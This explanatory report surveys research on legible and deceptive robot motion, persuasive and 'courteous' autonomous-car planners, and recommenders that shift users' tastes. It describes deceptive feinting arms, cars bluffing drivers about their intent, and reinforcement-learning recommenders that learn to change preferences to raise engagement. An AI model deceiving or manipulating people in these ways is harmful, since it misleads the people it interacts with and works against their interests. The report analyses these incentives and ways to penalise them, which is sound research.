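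In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation. The observer in the formula never considers that the robot might want neither bottle, or might be broken. They add a hypothesis to cover such cases, with a low starting probability, under which every movement is equally likely. A very roundabout path is improbable whichever bottle the robot wants, so an observer who sees one now starts to believe that something else is going on.

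### What people gain from it

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and people's trust and comfort in tests of a robot working alongside a person. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites an earlier user study in which people significantly preferred legible motion to motion that only avoided obstacles or minimised cost.

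When two people meet in a corridor, each can see where the other is heading but needs to know which side the other will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came the other way. The robot used five planners in turn, and people rated each one on nine-point scales.

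| What the planner tried to show | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |
| A passing side picked at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| A passing side adapted to the person | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| The passing side already emerging from both movements | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 |

The planner that signalled the destination did worst, even though most earlier work on legible motion signals destinations. The two adaptive planners did best, but part of their advantage may come from getting out of the way, since one of them chose whichever side the person seemed less likely to take. The planner that picked a side at random is a cleaner test of signalling alone. With it, people changed speed less abruptly than with no signal (p < 0.05), but they didn't rate the robot as more competent. The planners also didn't differ significantly in how quickly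 and accurately people felt they could tell where the robot was going, although that question suits a destination better than a passing side. In a second study, with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently improve.

A robot can use other signals along with motion to show what it intends. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, combined a robot's movements with touch signals from a device that the person wore. People found this robot easier to understand than one that simply avoided collisions, and trusted it more.

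Three of the hallway planners scored a movement partly by the probability that a modelled pedestrian would assign to the robot's chosen intent. This gave them an influence incentive, because changing the pedestrian's belief raised the score. The incentive looks harmless because the belief it encourages is true.

### The same formula turned around

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, used the same model of the observer to plan motion that hides the goal. Their longer journal version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), writes the objective as

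minimise ∫ P(G_actual | path up to time t) dt

A legible planner maximises this quantity, usually with extra weight on the early part of the path. A deceptive planner minimises it, which is the same as maximising the probability of the wrong goal when there are only two. In the bottle example, the deceptive hand would swing 15 centimetres to the left before going to the bottle on the right. Halfway there, the observer would give the bottle on the right a probability of 0.09. The deceptive path is 57 centimetres long, compared with 46 for its legible mirror image, because the hand has to come back from the left.

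People who watched videos of deceptive motion were usually fooled until near the end. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa then had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that a robot arm was about to take. After two practice rounds without deception, the arm misled them. Their trust in the robot fell (p < 0.01), but five of the 12 didn't think the deception was intentional. Some of them thought the arm's design forced it to move that way.

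In a further test, 51 people guessed a simulated robot's goal in six rounds. A robot that always feinted towards the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the sixth. The robot that fooled people most over the six rounds feinted in the first and then chose at random between feinting and moving legibly, so people kept believing its signals because some of them were true.

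Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the observer can't distinguish motion that leads to a true conclusion from motion that leads to a false one. The difference lies in the robot's actual goal, which the observer can't see. The planning paper *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) treats legible and illegible motion together, for several observers at once.

### What a nudge tells another driver

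Drivers and pedestrians already read intentions from how cars move. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) cites a video study in which people saw a driver who slowed to open a gap as cooperative, and evidence that the timing and strength of braking signal to pedestrians whether a driver is yielding. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) says drivers reveal their intent through small changes in speed or path, but warns that human drivers and automated cars can misread each other. One of the experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) observed that slowing can also invite a pedestrian to cross.

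A car that follows a simple rule doesn't necessarily signal its intentions clearly. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 people drive through junctions without traffic lights in virtual reality. One car responded to them the way human drivers had in earlier recordings, and people were less stressed and less hesitant with it than with cars that always or never tried to yield. The "yielding" car slowed down but kept rolling towards the junction, so its movement may have been hard to read.

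In the merge example, the car intends to enter the gap only if the driver behind brakes, and a half-metre drift towards the line can't easily convey that condition. The drift is a truthful warning if the car will merge whatever the driver does, but it creates a false expectation if the car would back out as soon as the driver held speed.

A sensible driver may have to give way to bluffs. With the losses used earlier, 3 points for braking and 100 for a crash, braking is the better choice if there is even a 4% chance that the car will merge regardless. If four in every 100 cars that nudge will do so, the driver brakes for all 100 and loses 300 points. The driver would lose only 12 if the other 96 didn't nudge.

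Sometimes the movement creates the intention it seems to reveal. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, simulated a car that moves so that the other driver comes to believe it will cross a junction first. Against drivers who began by expecting to go first themselves, the car reached the junction first in 87.8% of 1,000 runs, compared with none for a car that didn't plan to persuade. There were no collisions. But the simulated drivers always gave way once they thought the car was more likely to lead than to follow. When the car's model put the chance of their switching at 95% instead of 100%, it stopped trying to persuade these drivers and never reached the junction first. Whether it "intended" to go first depended on whether it expected them to let it. (The car that backed up at a junction, by contrast, gave a true signal, because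 it did let the driver go first.)

### Announcing the rule in advance

Peng and colleagues try to make such signals honest by having the car commit to a public rule before each encounter. The rule sets how often the car will nudge forward when it intends to go, and how often when it intends to stop. They call the method Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion, borrowing the idea of Bayesian persuasion from economics.

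The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and commits to an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor reports every result truthfully. The investigation points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. An investigation that always found the truth would have led the judge to convict in only 30% of cases.

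In the version for cars, an autonomous car and a human driver reach a junction together. The driver can go straight through or wait until the way is clear. Going straight through earns the driver 1 point if the autonomous car stops and loses 3 if it goes. Waiting earns 0 if the autonomous car goes and loses 1 if it would have stopped. With these payoffs, the driver should wait if the probability that the autonomous car will go is above 0.4. The driver initially estimates that probability at 0.2.

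Peng and colleagues add a trust level θ, between 0 and 1, for how far the driver takes the nudge into account:

belief = (1 − θ) · prior belief + θ · belief after full Bayesian updating

Their minimum-trust theorem states that in any such situation, no signalling rule can change what the person does if their trust is below some threshold. The most convincing nudge would make a fully trusting driver certain that the car will go. A driver with trust θ would put the probability of that at 0.2(1 − θ) + θ, which reaches 0.4 only if θ is at least 0.25. If the driver's trust is lower than that, the car should yield.

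Above that threshold, the car always nudges when it intends to go. It also nudges when it intends to stop, as often as it can while still persuading the driver. The researchers ran each strategy for an hour of simulated traffic, with eight automated cars, eight human-driven ones and driver trust set at 0.6.

| Car's strategy | Crossings with a collision | Crossings where the driver was cautious |
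|---|---|---|
| Never nudge, always yield | 0% | 0% |
| Nudge as if the driver had full trust | 20.3% | 0% |
| Nudge to suit the driver's actual trust | 0% | 38.0% |

The car that assumed full trust nudged forward 1.45 units, but persuading a driver with trust of 0.6 took 1.64. The car went anyway, and they collided. The successful car had the exact value of the driver's trust, and the simulated driver updated by the same formula the car used to plan. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on people.

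### Who gains from an open rule

Peng and colleagues say their method is transparent and works "without resorting to manipulation". Committing to a rule in advance prevents the car from deciding on the spot to mislead a particular driver, and a driver who knows the rule can correctly judge how likely a nudging car is to go. But the rule can still benefit the car to the driver's disadvantage. At a trust level of 0.6, the car nudges in about 22% of the cases in which it will stop, so 47% of all nudges come from cars that will stop.

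If the car nudged only when it meant to go, instead of bluffing, the driver would be cautious at the right times and there would still be no collisions. The driver would average 0.8 points per crossing, compared with 0.45 under the persuasive rule. The car bluffs because a cautious driver counts as a success in its own score, even when the car is going to stop. Extra caution might protect a cyclist whom neither driver has noticed, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

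More trust makes the driver worse off, because the car can bluff more often. At full trust, the driver averages 0.2 points, the same as they would earn by going straight through every time without signals. Similarly, a judge who follows the prosecutor's investigation is right in 70% of cases, the same as one who acquits everyone. Being open about the rule doesn't give the prosecutor or the car any reason to choose one that helps the judge or the driver.

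Real drivers may not know the rule. Peng and colleagues allow for this by choosing a nudge whose length would lead a driver to the same belief by intuition alone. They assume that a driver's confidence that the car will go increases linearly with the length of the nudge. If the assumption holds, the persuasion works just as well on someone who has never heard of the rule. If people instead take a nudge to mean that the car is definitely coming, as they might from a human driver, nearly half of the nudges will mislead them.

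Bluffing also leaves no safety margin. The car bluffs so often that a nudge raises the driver's belief to exactly 0.4, the minimum needed to stop the driver from going straight through. If the driver's trust were 0.59 instead of 0.6, the belief would reach only 0.397, and the driver would go straight through after every nudge, including those from cars that were about to go. If the car never bluffed, a nudge would raise the belief to 0.68 at a trust of 0.6, and nudges would work as long as trust was at least 0.25.

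## The courteous car: charging a planner for the trouble it causes

The bluffing car makes drivers wait for nothing because their lost time doesn't count in its score. Engineers can change this by including that time in the score. Sun, Zhan and colleagues proposed doing so in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), after influence-aware planners had started cutting people off and inching into junctions to go first. They argue that a selfish objective did little harm while cars planned around fixed forecasts, because such cars mostly stayed out of everyone's way. Once a car can get people to move aside, its objective has to reflect the inconvenience to them.

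### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues work with costs, so the car looks for the plan with the lowest total:

C_R = C_self + λ · C_court

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. C_court is the courtesy term, which measures the inconvenience to the human driver, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The courtesy term is

C_court = max{0, C_H − C_alt}

Here C_H is the driver's cost if the car carries out its plan and the driver gives the best reply. C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative situation, for which the researchers consider three possibilities:

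- The car isn't there.
- The car does whatever is best for the driver, such as braking to make room or blocking another vehicle.
- The car keeps doing what it was already doing, such as holding its speed.

If the driver ends up better off than in the alternative, the term is zero, so the car gets no credit for the improvement. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. That account would support giving gains less weight than losses, but the formula ignores gains entirely.

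In the merge example, the driver loses 3 points by braking and would lose nothing if the car were absent. If w is the weight on that loss, a successful merge earns the car 5 − 3w points instead of 5, and merging has an expected value of

(5 − 3w)p − 100(1 − p) = (105 − 3w)p − 100

At w = 1, the car merges only if the probability of braking is above 0.980, instead of 0.952. This means braking must be more than 50 times as likely as not braking, compared with 20 times before. When w is 5/3 or more, the charge cancels the 5-point gain, so the car never merges, even if it is certain that the driver will brake.

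This calculation leaves out what the driver loses in a crash. If that loss is also 100 points, the threshold at w = 1 rises further, to 0.990.

The car still has an influence incentive at any courtesy weight w below 5/3. At w = 1, the driver's braking raises the car's score for merging from −100 to 2. The courtesy term penalizes influence, but the car will still influence the driver whenever the merge is worth more than the penalty.

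### What the car does with a courtesy term

Sun and colleagues simulated traffic at one-tenth scale, with a planner that looked one second ahead. In one lane change, the selfish car merged just in front of the human driver, who had to brake. As λ, the weight on courtesy, increased, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could hold a steady speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind the driver. At a junction, the selfish car turned left at once, which forced a driver going straight to brake. The courteous car waited in the middle of the junction for the driver to pass.

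All three alternatives led to the same behavior in these scenes, because in each of them the driver would have carried on undisturbed. They led to different behavior when the human driver wanted to turn right and the car was approaching from the left. If the car were absent or as helpful as possible, the driver could turn immediately. Measured against either of these alternatives, the penalty for going first was too high, so the car slowed down. If the car had just kept going, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so measured against that alternative there was no penalty, and the car went first.

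In another scene, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so the car had to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. A third vehicle was following the car and could also get in the driver's way. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the driver had passed. Sun and colleagues describe this as truly collaborative, though perhaps impractical on real roads. The courtesy term covered only the human driver, so it did not penalize the car for obstructing the third vehicle, which might also carry a person in real traffic.

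### Whether human drivers are courteous

The researchers then looked for courtesy in 153 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 of them to learn two cost functions, one with only the merging driver's own concerns and one with the courtesy term added. They compared the paths each produced with the real paths in the other 53. The courteous version came much closer to what people had done and left longer gaps in front of the driver behind.

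People may have left those gaps to protect themselves. The safety measure in the selfish version used only the distance to other cars, not how fast they were approaching. The courtesy term rises when the driver behind has to slow down, so it may have supplied missing information about danger. Adding it also cut the weight on the car's speed from about 20,800 to 196, so it is hard to interpret the learned weights as a measure of how much drivers care about each other.

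### Deciding what counts as harm

The alternative affects the car's choice only when the driver's cost falls below C_alt and the term stops at zero. Otherwise, subtracting C_alt doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, because C_alt is the same for every plan the car considers at that moment.

If the alternative is the most helpful car possible, no plan can give the driver a lower cost, so the car drives exactly as if its designers had added the driver's whole cost to its own. Sun and colleagues had rejected that simpler design because it would penalize the car for costs it didn't cause, and might make it too cautious. Using an absent car as the alternative usually gives the same result, since a car's presence seldom leaves a driver better off.

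The third alternative does change the car's choices, and it creates a loophole. Suppose that in the merge example the car is already drifting towards the line, and that if it kept drifting the driver would lose 2 points. The car then pays for only 1 of the 3 points that a full merge costs the driver, and the threshold at w = 1 drops from 0.980 to 0.962. It also gets no credit for pulling back and sparing the driver those 2 points. Because the software replans every tenth of a second, each small encroachment can become part of the next baseline. (A later section compares baselines outside driving.)

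Another option is to compare the car with what people are entitled to expect. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how many collision-free movements one road user leaves another:

FeAR = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V_actual is the size of the set of accelerations the other person can choose without a collision, given what the first road user does. V_expected is the size that set would have had if the first road user had made the normally expected move. A positive score means the first road user was assertive, and a negative score means they were courteous. In a worked example where the expected move is to hold course and speed, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian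 slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1.

Slowing down isn't always courteous by this measure. When two paths cross, one road user scores 0.1 for slowing down and staying in the way, but −0.2 for speeding up and clearing it. The score also depends on how people are expected to move. Two people walking side by side who separate to let a third through count as courteous if the norm is to hold one's ground, but as assertive if everyone is supposed to move left.

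The measure doesn't require an estimate of what anyone wants, but it gives a swerve that nobody would choose the same weight as an equally large set of useful movements. It also fails when two people close in on a third from both sides. Each scores 0 because the other would have caused a collision anyway.

### How selfish a car should be

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested different levels of consideration on people. Their planner maximises

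R = α · R_car + (1 − α) · R_driver

where α is the selfishness factor. At α = 1 the car ignores the driver's reward, and at α = 0 it ignores its own. The driver's reward counts in full, with no baseline. This corresponds to a weight of w = (1 − α)/α in the merge example, so the threshold is 0.971 at α = 0.6, and the car never merges if α is 0.375 or less.

The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 with driving licences. Each participant used a keyboard to steer a simulated car, which started beside the automated one. The two cars had to swap lanes within 100 or 200 metres. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its new lane.

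| Selfishness factor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Automated car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

People merged significantly sooner with the car at α = 0.6 than with the fully selfish one (p < 0.05), and the car did at least as well. There were only about 54 runs per setting, so except for the completely unselfish car, most of the differences in failure rates reflect only a few runs.

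The completely unselfish car failed so often because nothing in its objective favoured either lane once the human had merged. It steered back and forth, apparently at random. People rated it the least considerate, although it was the only one that optimised solely for their reward. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people have to see a driver as rational before they see it as considerate. Among the other five settings, the more selfish the car was, the less likely people were to call it considerate.

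Changing α also changed the human model. The planner looks for the best joint plan for both cars and predicts that the human will carry out their part of it. At α = 1, it therefore predicts that the person will work towards the car's goal and disregard their own. Bansal and colleagues think this wrong prediction explains why the selfish car did no better for itself. Their experiment can't separate the benefit of being considerate from the benefit of predicting people more accurately, because they didn't keep the human model fixed while changing α.

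### Measuring the burden on other traffic

Newer studies measure what other road users experience when an automated car replaces another driver. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had 20 people merge in a virtual-reality simulator, either with each other, as the baseline, or with a car running an adapted version of the 2016 influence-aware planner. Participants believed they were always meeting another person.

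The 400 trials between humans had 3 collisions and the 400 with the automated car had 11, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The merging order differed only slightly. But people spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, and they felt safe less often after encountering it. One participant called it "aggressive, reckless". A courtesy term based on speed, braking and distance would miss much of this extra attention and unease. The researchers had to retune the planner for their simulator, so other settings might have bothered people less.

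In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put language models in control of simulated cars. They reran each scene with the simulator's own driving program and compared the effects on surrounding traffic. In scenes with several model-driven cars, every model they tested lowered the share of other vehicles that reached their destinations. GPT-5.6-Sol drove very cautiously, averaging only 11.4 kilometres per hour with no collisions, but it placed the largest overall burden on others, mostly through delays and missed arrivals.

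The measure of delay, like the courtesy term, gives no credit for improvements. If one vehicle arrives 10 seconds late and another 10 seconds early, the measure records 10 seconds of harm. Random differences between two runs can therefore look like harm even if the car has no effect on average.

*Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares driving programs on simulated roads from six US cities, with each program driving either all the vehicles or about 30% of them. It scores the whole traffic system out of 100 for delay, collisions, hard braking and other effects. A simple rule-based controller scored 71.8, while the best program that drove from sensor data scored 54.2, even though it does well in tests of a single car's driving. The rule-based controller had the advantage of receiving exact positions from the simulator. The scores rank the programs, but they don't show whether adding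 any of them improves or worsens traffic.

The effect on the whole road matters because one driver's braking can make the drivers behind brake too. Suppose four following drivers in the merge example lose 1 point each. Other people now lose 7 points in total and the car gains 5, so at w = 1 the car should wait even if the first driver is certain to brake. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term covers only one driver, and they leave courtesy to many people for future work.

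### Estimating the cost and choosing the weight

The car can penalize itself only for the losses its human model predicts. If a driver towing a trailer loses 30 points by braking, but the model predicts a loss of 3, a car with w = 1 calculates a combined gain of 2 points from a merge that actually produces a combined loss of 25.

Watching how people drive doesn't fully reveal how much they lose when the car gets in their way. A driver who always chooses the best response would behave the same if every reward were ten times larger. In models where an action's probability grows exponentially with its reward, larger rewards make choices more consistent. A driver with steady habits can then appear to have more at stake than an erratic one, and the car would have to show that driver more courtesy.

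Even with perfect estimates, someone has to choose the weight. Sun and colleagues suggest learning it from human drivers, or setting it higher than people do, especially when the car has no passengers. They warn that a learned weight describes how people drive, which may not be how the car should drive. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) use recorded traffic to infer how far each driver departs from what they would prefer to do to accommodate others. The same caution applies here, because a car that copied this pattern would also copy any unfairness in it.

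Bansal and colleagues suggest letting passengers adjust the selfishness factor, so someone in a hurry could choose a less considerate car. The person who benefits from the merge would then decide how much the other driver's loss counts. The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* said that courteous driving helps earn trust, which supports a high weight on that loss, but that too much caution disrupts traffic, which supports a lower one. A high weight may also encourage people to push in, as they did at the one-lane bridge when the car always backed off.

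When several people are on the road, the designer must also decide how to combine their losses. George and colleagues show that a car may move very differently depending on whether it minimises the average restriction on others or the restriction on the person worst affected.

### Charging for cost or for any change

A courtesy term lets the car change what a driver does as long as the driver is no worse off. *SACSoN* (2023) describes a stricter aim for an indoor robot, which is trained to keep people's behavior as close as possible to what it would have been if the robot had not been there.

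If a driver wants to move into the car's lane and the car slows down to open a gap, the driver can change lanes and arrive sooner. The courtesy term would not penalize the car for this, but a penalty on changed behavior would, so the car would do better under that penalty by leaving the driver stuck. If the car instead follows a metre behind a driver who is frightened but keeps a steady speed, the penalty on changed behavior would be zero because the driving hasn't changed. A courtesy term could still penalize the danger or the fear if the driver's cost function includes them.

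Penalizing a planner for any change in people's behaviour lets the designer avoid estimating what they want. The designer still has to predict what they would have done without the robot, and decide whether a 10-centimetre swerve matters more than slowing down by 1 kilometre per hour. Penalizing the planner for the cost it imposes on a driver works only while the driver's standards stay the same. A recommender that changes its users' tastes could lower their measured cost without serving them any better by their original standards.

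## The recommender that shifts what its users like

Some tastes lead to more engagement with a recommender than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give several reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with a strong liking for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild interests. People who choose predictably are also easier to serve. If a recommender's score depends on engagement over months, the score rises when a user acquires a taste that leads to more engagement.

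### When a shift pays

Suppose a user likes documentaries, and each session of them earns the recommender 5 points of engagement, while a session of quiz clips earns only 3. After 10 sessions of clips, the user has come to like them, and every later session of clips earns 8. Compared with showing documentaries, the recommender loses 20 points over the first 10 sessions and then gains 3 per session, so it is ahead after 17 sessions in total.

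A short-sighted system, which picks whatever scores best right now, would show this user documentaries forever. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward, can find the better long-term plan. Over 100 sessions, documentaries earn 500 points and the switch to clips earns 750. The system has an influence incentive because the user's new taste raises its score, even if nobody programmed it to change anyone's tastes.

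Real platforms do have long-term aims. Netflix's recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for long-term member retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). But the software doesn't necessarily plan months ahead, because a company can choose immediate signals that predict retention and then train a system that optimises only for those signals.

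Short-sightedness hides the incentive from the system (a later section covers this kind of remedy), but a short-sighted recommender can still narrow people's tastes if it keeps showing them what they clicked on last.

### Predicting tastes under an untried recommender

Carroll and colleagues want designers to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. The available data are logs from older recommenders, which record the feeds people saw and the items they chose, but not what they liked. The method has four steps:

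1. A neural network reads a user's past feeds and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's tastes at the next step.
2. A choice model converts those tastes and the next feed into a probability for each item. The researchers assume the form of this model and don't learn it.
3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.
4. To test a new recommender, the software lets it pick a feed, samples a choice from the model, adds both to the user's history and repeats.

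A second version of the method uses someone's later choices to estimate the tastes they had when they arrived, then simulates what would have happened with a different recommender from the start. The researchers added this version because earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in the logs.

This is a human model like those in the driving planners, and it can fail in the same way. It has to predict how people will respond to feeds that the older systems may never have shown them.

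### Safe shifts and the shift penalty

People's tastes change without any help from a recommender, so a designer can't treat every change as harmful. Defining the harmful ones is hard. Carroll and colleagues instead name a few changes that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They use two baselines:

- **Initial preferences.** The user's tastes stay as they were at the start. The researchers call this proposal "very crude".
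- **Natural preference shifts.** The user's tastes develop as they would have with random recommendations. Ideally, the baseline would be a person who knew about all the content and could choose freely among it, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

The distance from a baseline compares two scores for the items the user actually chose:

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item chosen at step t, u_t is the user's taste at that step, and u_t^safe is the taste they would have had under the baseline. Each product measures how well the item matches the corresponding taste. In the example, a session of clips scores 8 by the user's new tastes and 3 by the original ones, so it adds 5 to the distance from initial preferences.

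The penalized objective is

engagement − ν₁ · D(initial) − ν₂ · D(random)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of each shift penalty. With only the first penalty, a session of clips after the shift is worth 8 − 5ν₁ points, compared with 5 for documentaries. Once ν₁ is above 0.6, the shift never pays, however far ahead the system looks. If the user would have come to like clips just as much with random recommendations, the second penalty costs the system nothing.

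Unlike the courteous car's penalty, which stopped at zero, this distance can be negative. The system then earns credit for items that suit the baseline tastes better than the user's current ones. The whole objective can be rewritten as a weighted sum of three scores for the same items: by current tastes, by initial tastes and by the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally.

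### A simulation in which shifting pays

Nobody can look up a real person's tastes to check the method, so the researchers tested it on simulated users. Each taste and each item is a direction on a circle, and their match is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. All users start with tastes near 130°. They then tend to shift towards tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to contain more of whatever is most common in the current one.

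The probability that a user chooses an item is proportional to its share of the feed multiplied by exp(β × match), where β sets how consistently people choose what they like. The researchers made β depend on the user's taste, with a small peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. By this formula, a user at 80° who sees an even mix of content picks items with an average match of about 0.45, while a user at 270° averages about 0.86. A recommender can therefore raise the average match considerably by moving people to 270°.

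The table gives total scores per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The sums come from unrounded scores.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
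| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the short-sighted system, but what users watched had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The system pulled users from 130° towards 270°, and an item at 270° scores −0.77 by a taste of 130°. Random recommendations would have let most users drift towards 80°, and the same item scores −0.98 by that taste. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

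The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, to below even that of the ordinary short-sighted system. The penalized system's sum was much higher, partly because it was trained to maximise that sum.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this. The simulation shows that standard training can produce a system that shifts users' tastes to increase its reward, without anyone pointing out that option, and that a penalty can remove the gain. It can't show how much more reward some real tastes bring than others, or how easily people acquire them. The simulated users also had to choose something from every feed and could never leave, whereas a real documentary fan who was shown clips for 10 sessions might quit the platform.

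These scores use the simulated users' true tastes. The researchers also trained recommenders on the learned model alone. When they scored those recommenders against the true tastes, the penalized one had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36, so the penalty still worked.

The learned model was less reliable for detecting harmful systems. For the unpenalized system in the table, it estimated a score of 1.28 by initial tastes (the true score was −0.08) and 2.05 by tastes under random recommendations (the true score was −1.09). It ranked the systems correctly but made the worst one look fairly harmless. Its training data was also unusually helpful, since in half of the logs the recommender showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, much like the random baseline.

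### What happens when researchers change real feeds

Experiments on real platforms mostly measure political attitudes, which mix beliefs with preferences. The clearest evidence that a platform's own algorithm can change these attitudes comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023.

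About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. In this group, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). For example, 25.2% of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization (hostility towards the other party).

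Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes among people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. But the two groups had chosen their original feeds, so they may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Other researchers have reordered feeds themselves, using browser extensions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added more to others'. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.11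 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together, they reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, news knowledge or well-being, and people rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so most participants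 probably saw the ordinary ranking on their phones, which would have weakened any effect.

Some experiments changed what people saw without much changing what they thought or did. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week test with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Before the 2024 election, a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed did. After the election, it showed nearly 80% more. People came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, but didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

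In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated video recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and found little effect on their politics. The participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

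### Telling an effect from a strategy

None of these experiments shows a recommender changing people because doing so increased engagement. Piccardi's and Stray's groups chose the rankings themselves. X's algorithm was the platform's own, but posts in its feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that favoured popular posts could produce such a feed whether or not anyone's politics changed. In Piccardi's experiment, feelings towards the other party changed with no measurable gain in engagement, which suggests that optimising for engagement would be unlikely to teach a recommender to change them.

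A learned strategy would leave different evidence. The recommender would show videos that get less engagement now but make the user more profitable later, as with the quiz clips, and would stop doing so if its training no longer rewarded the later gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose designers used reinforcement learning because a recommendation can affect the user later. One improvement raised watch time by 0.85%, and another nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the usual top ranks. But the designers did not separately test whether planning for changes in users contributed to these gains.

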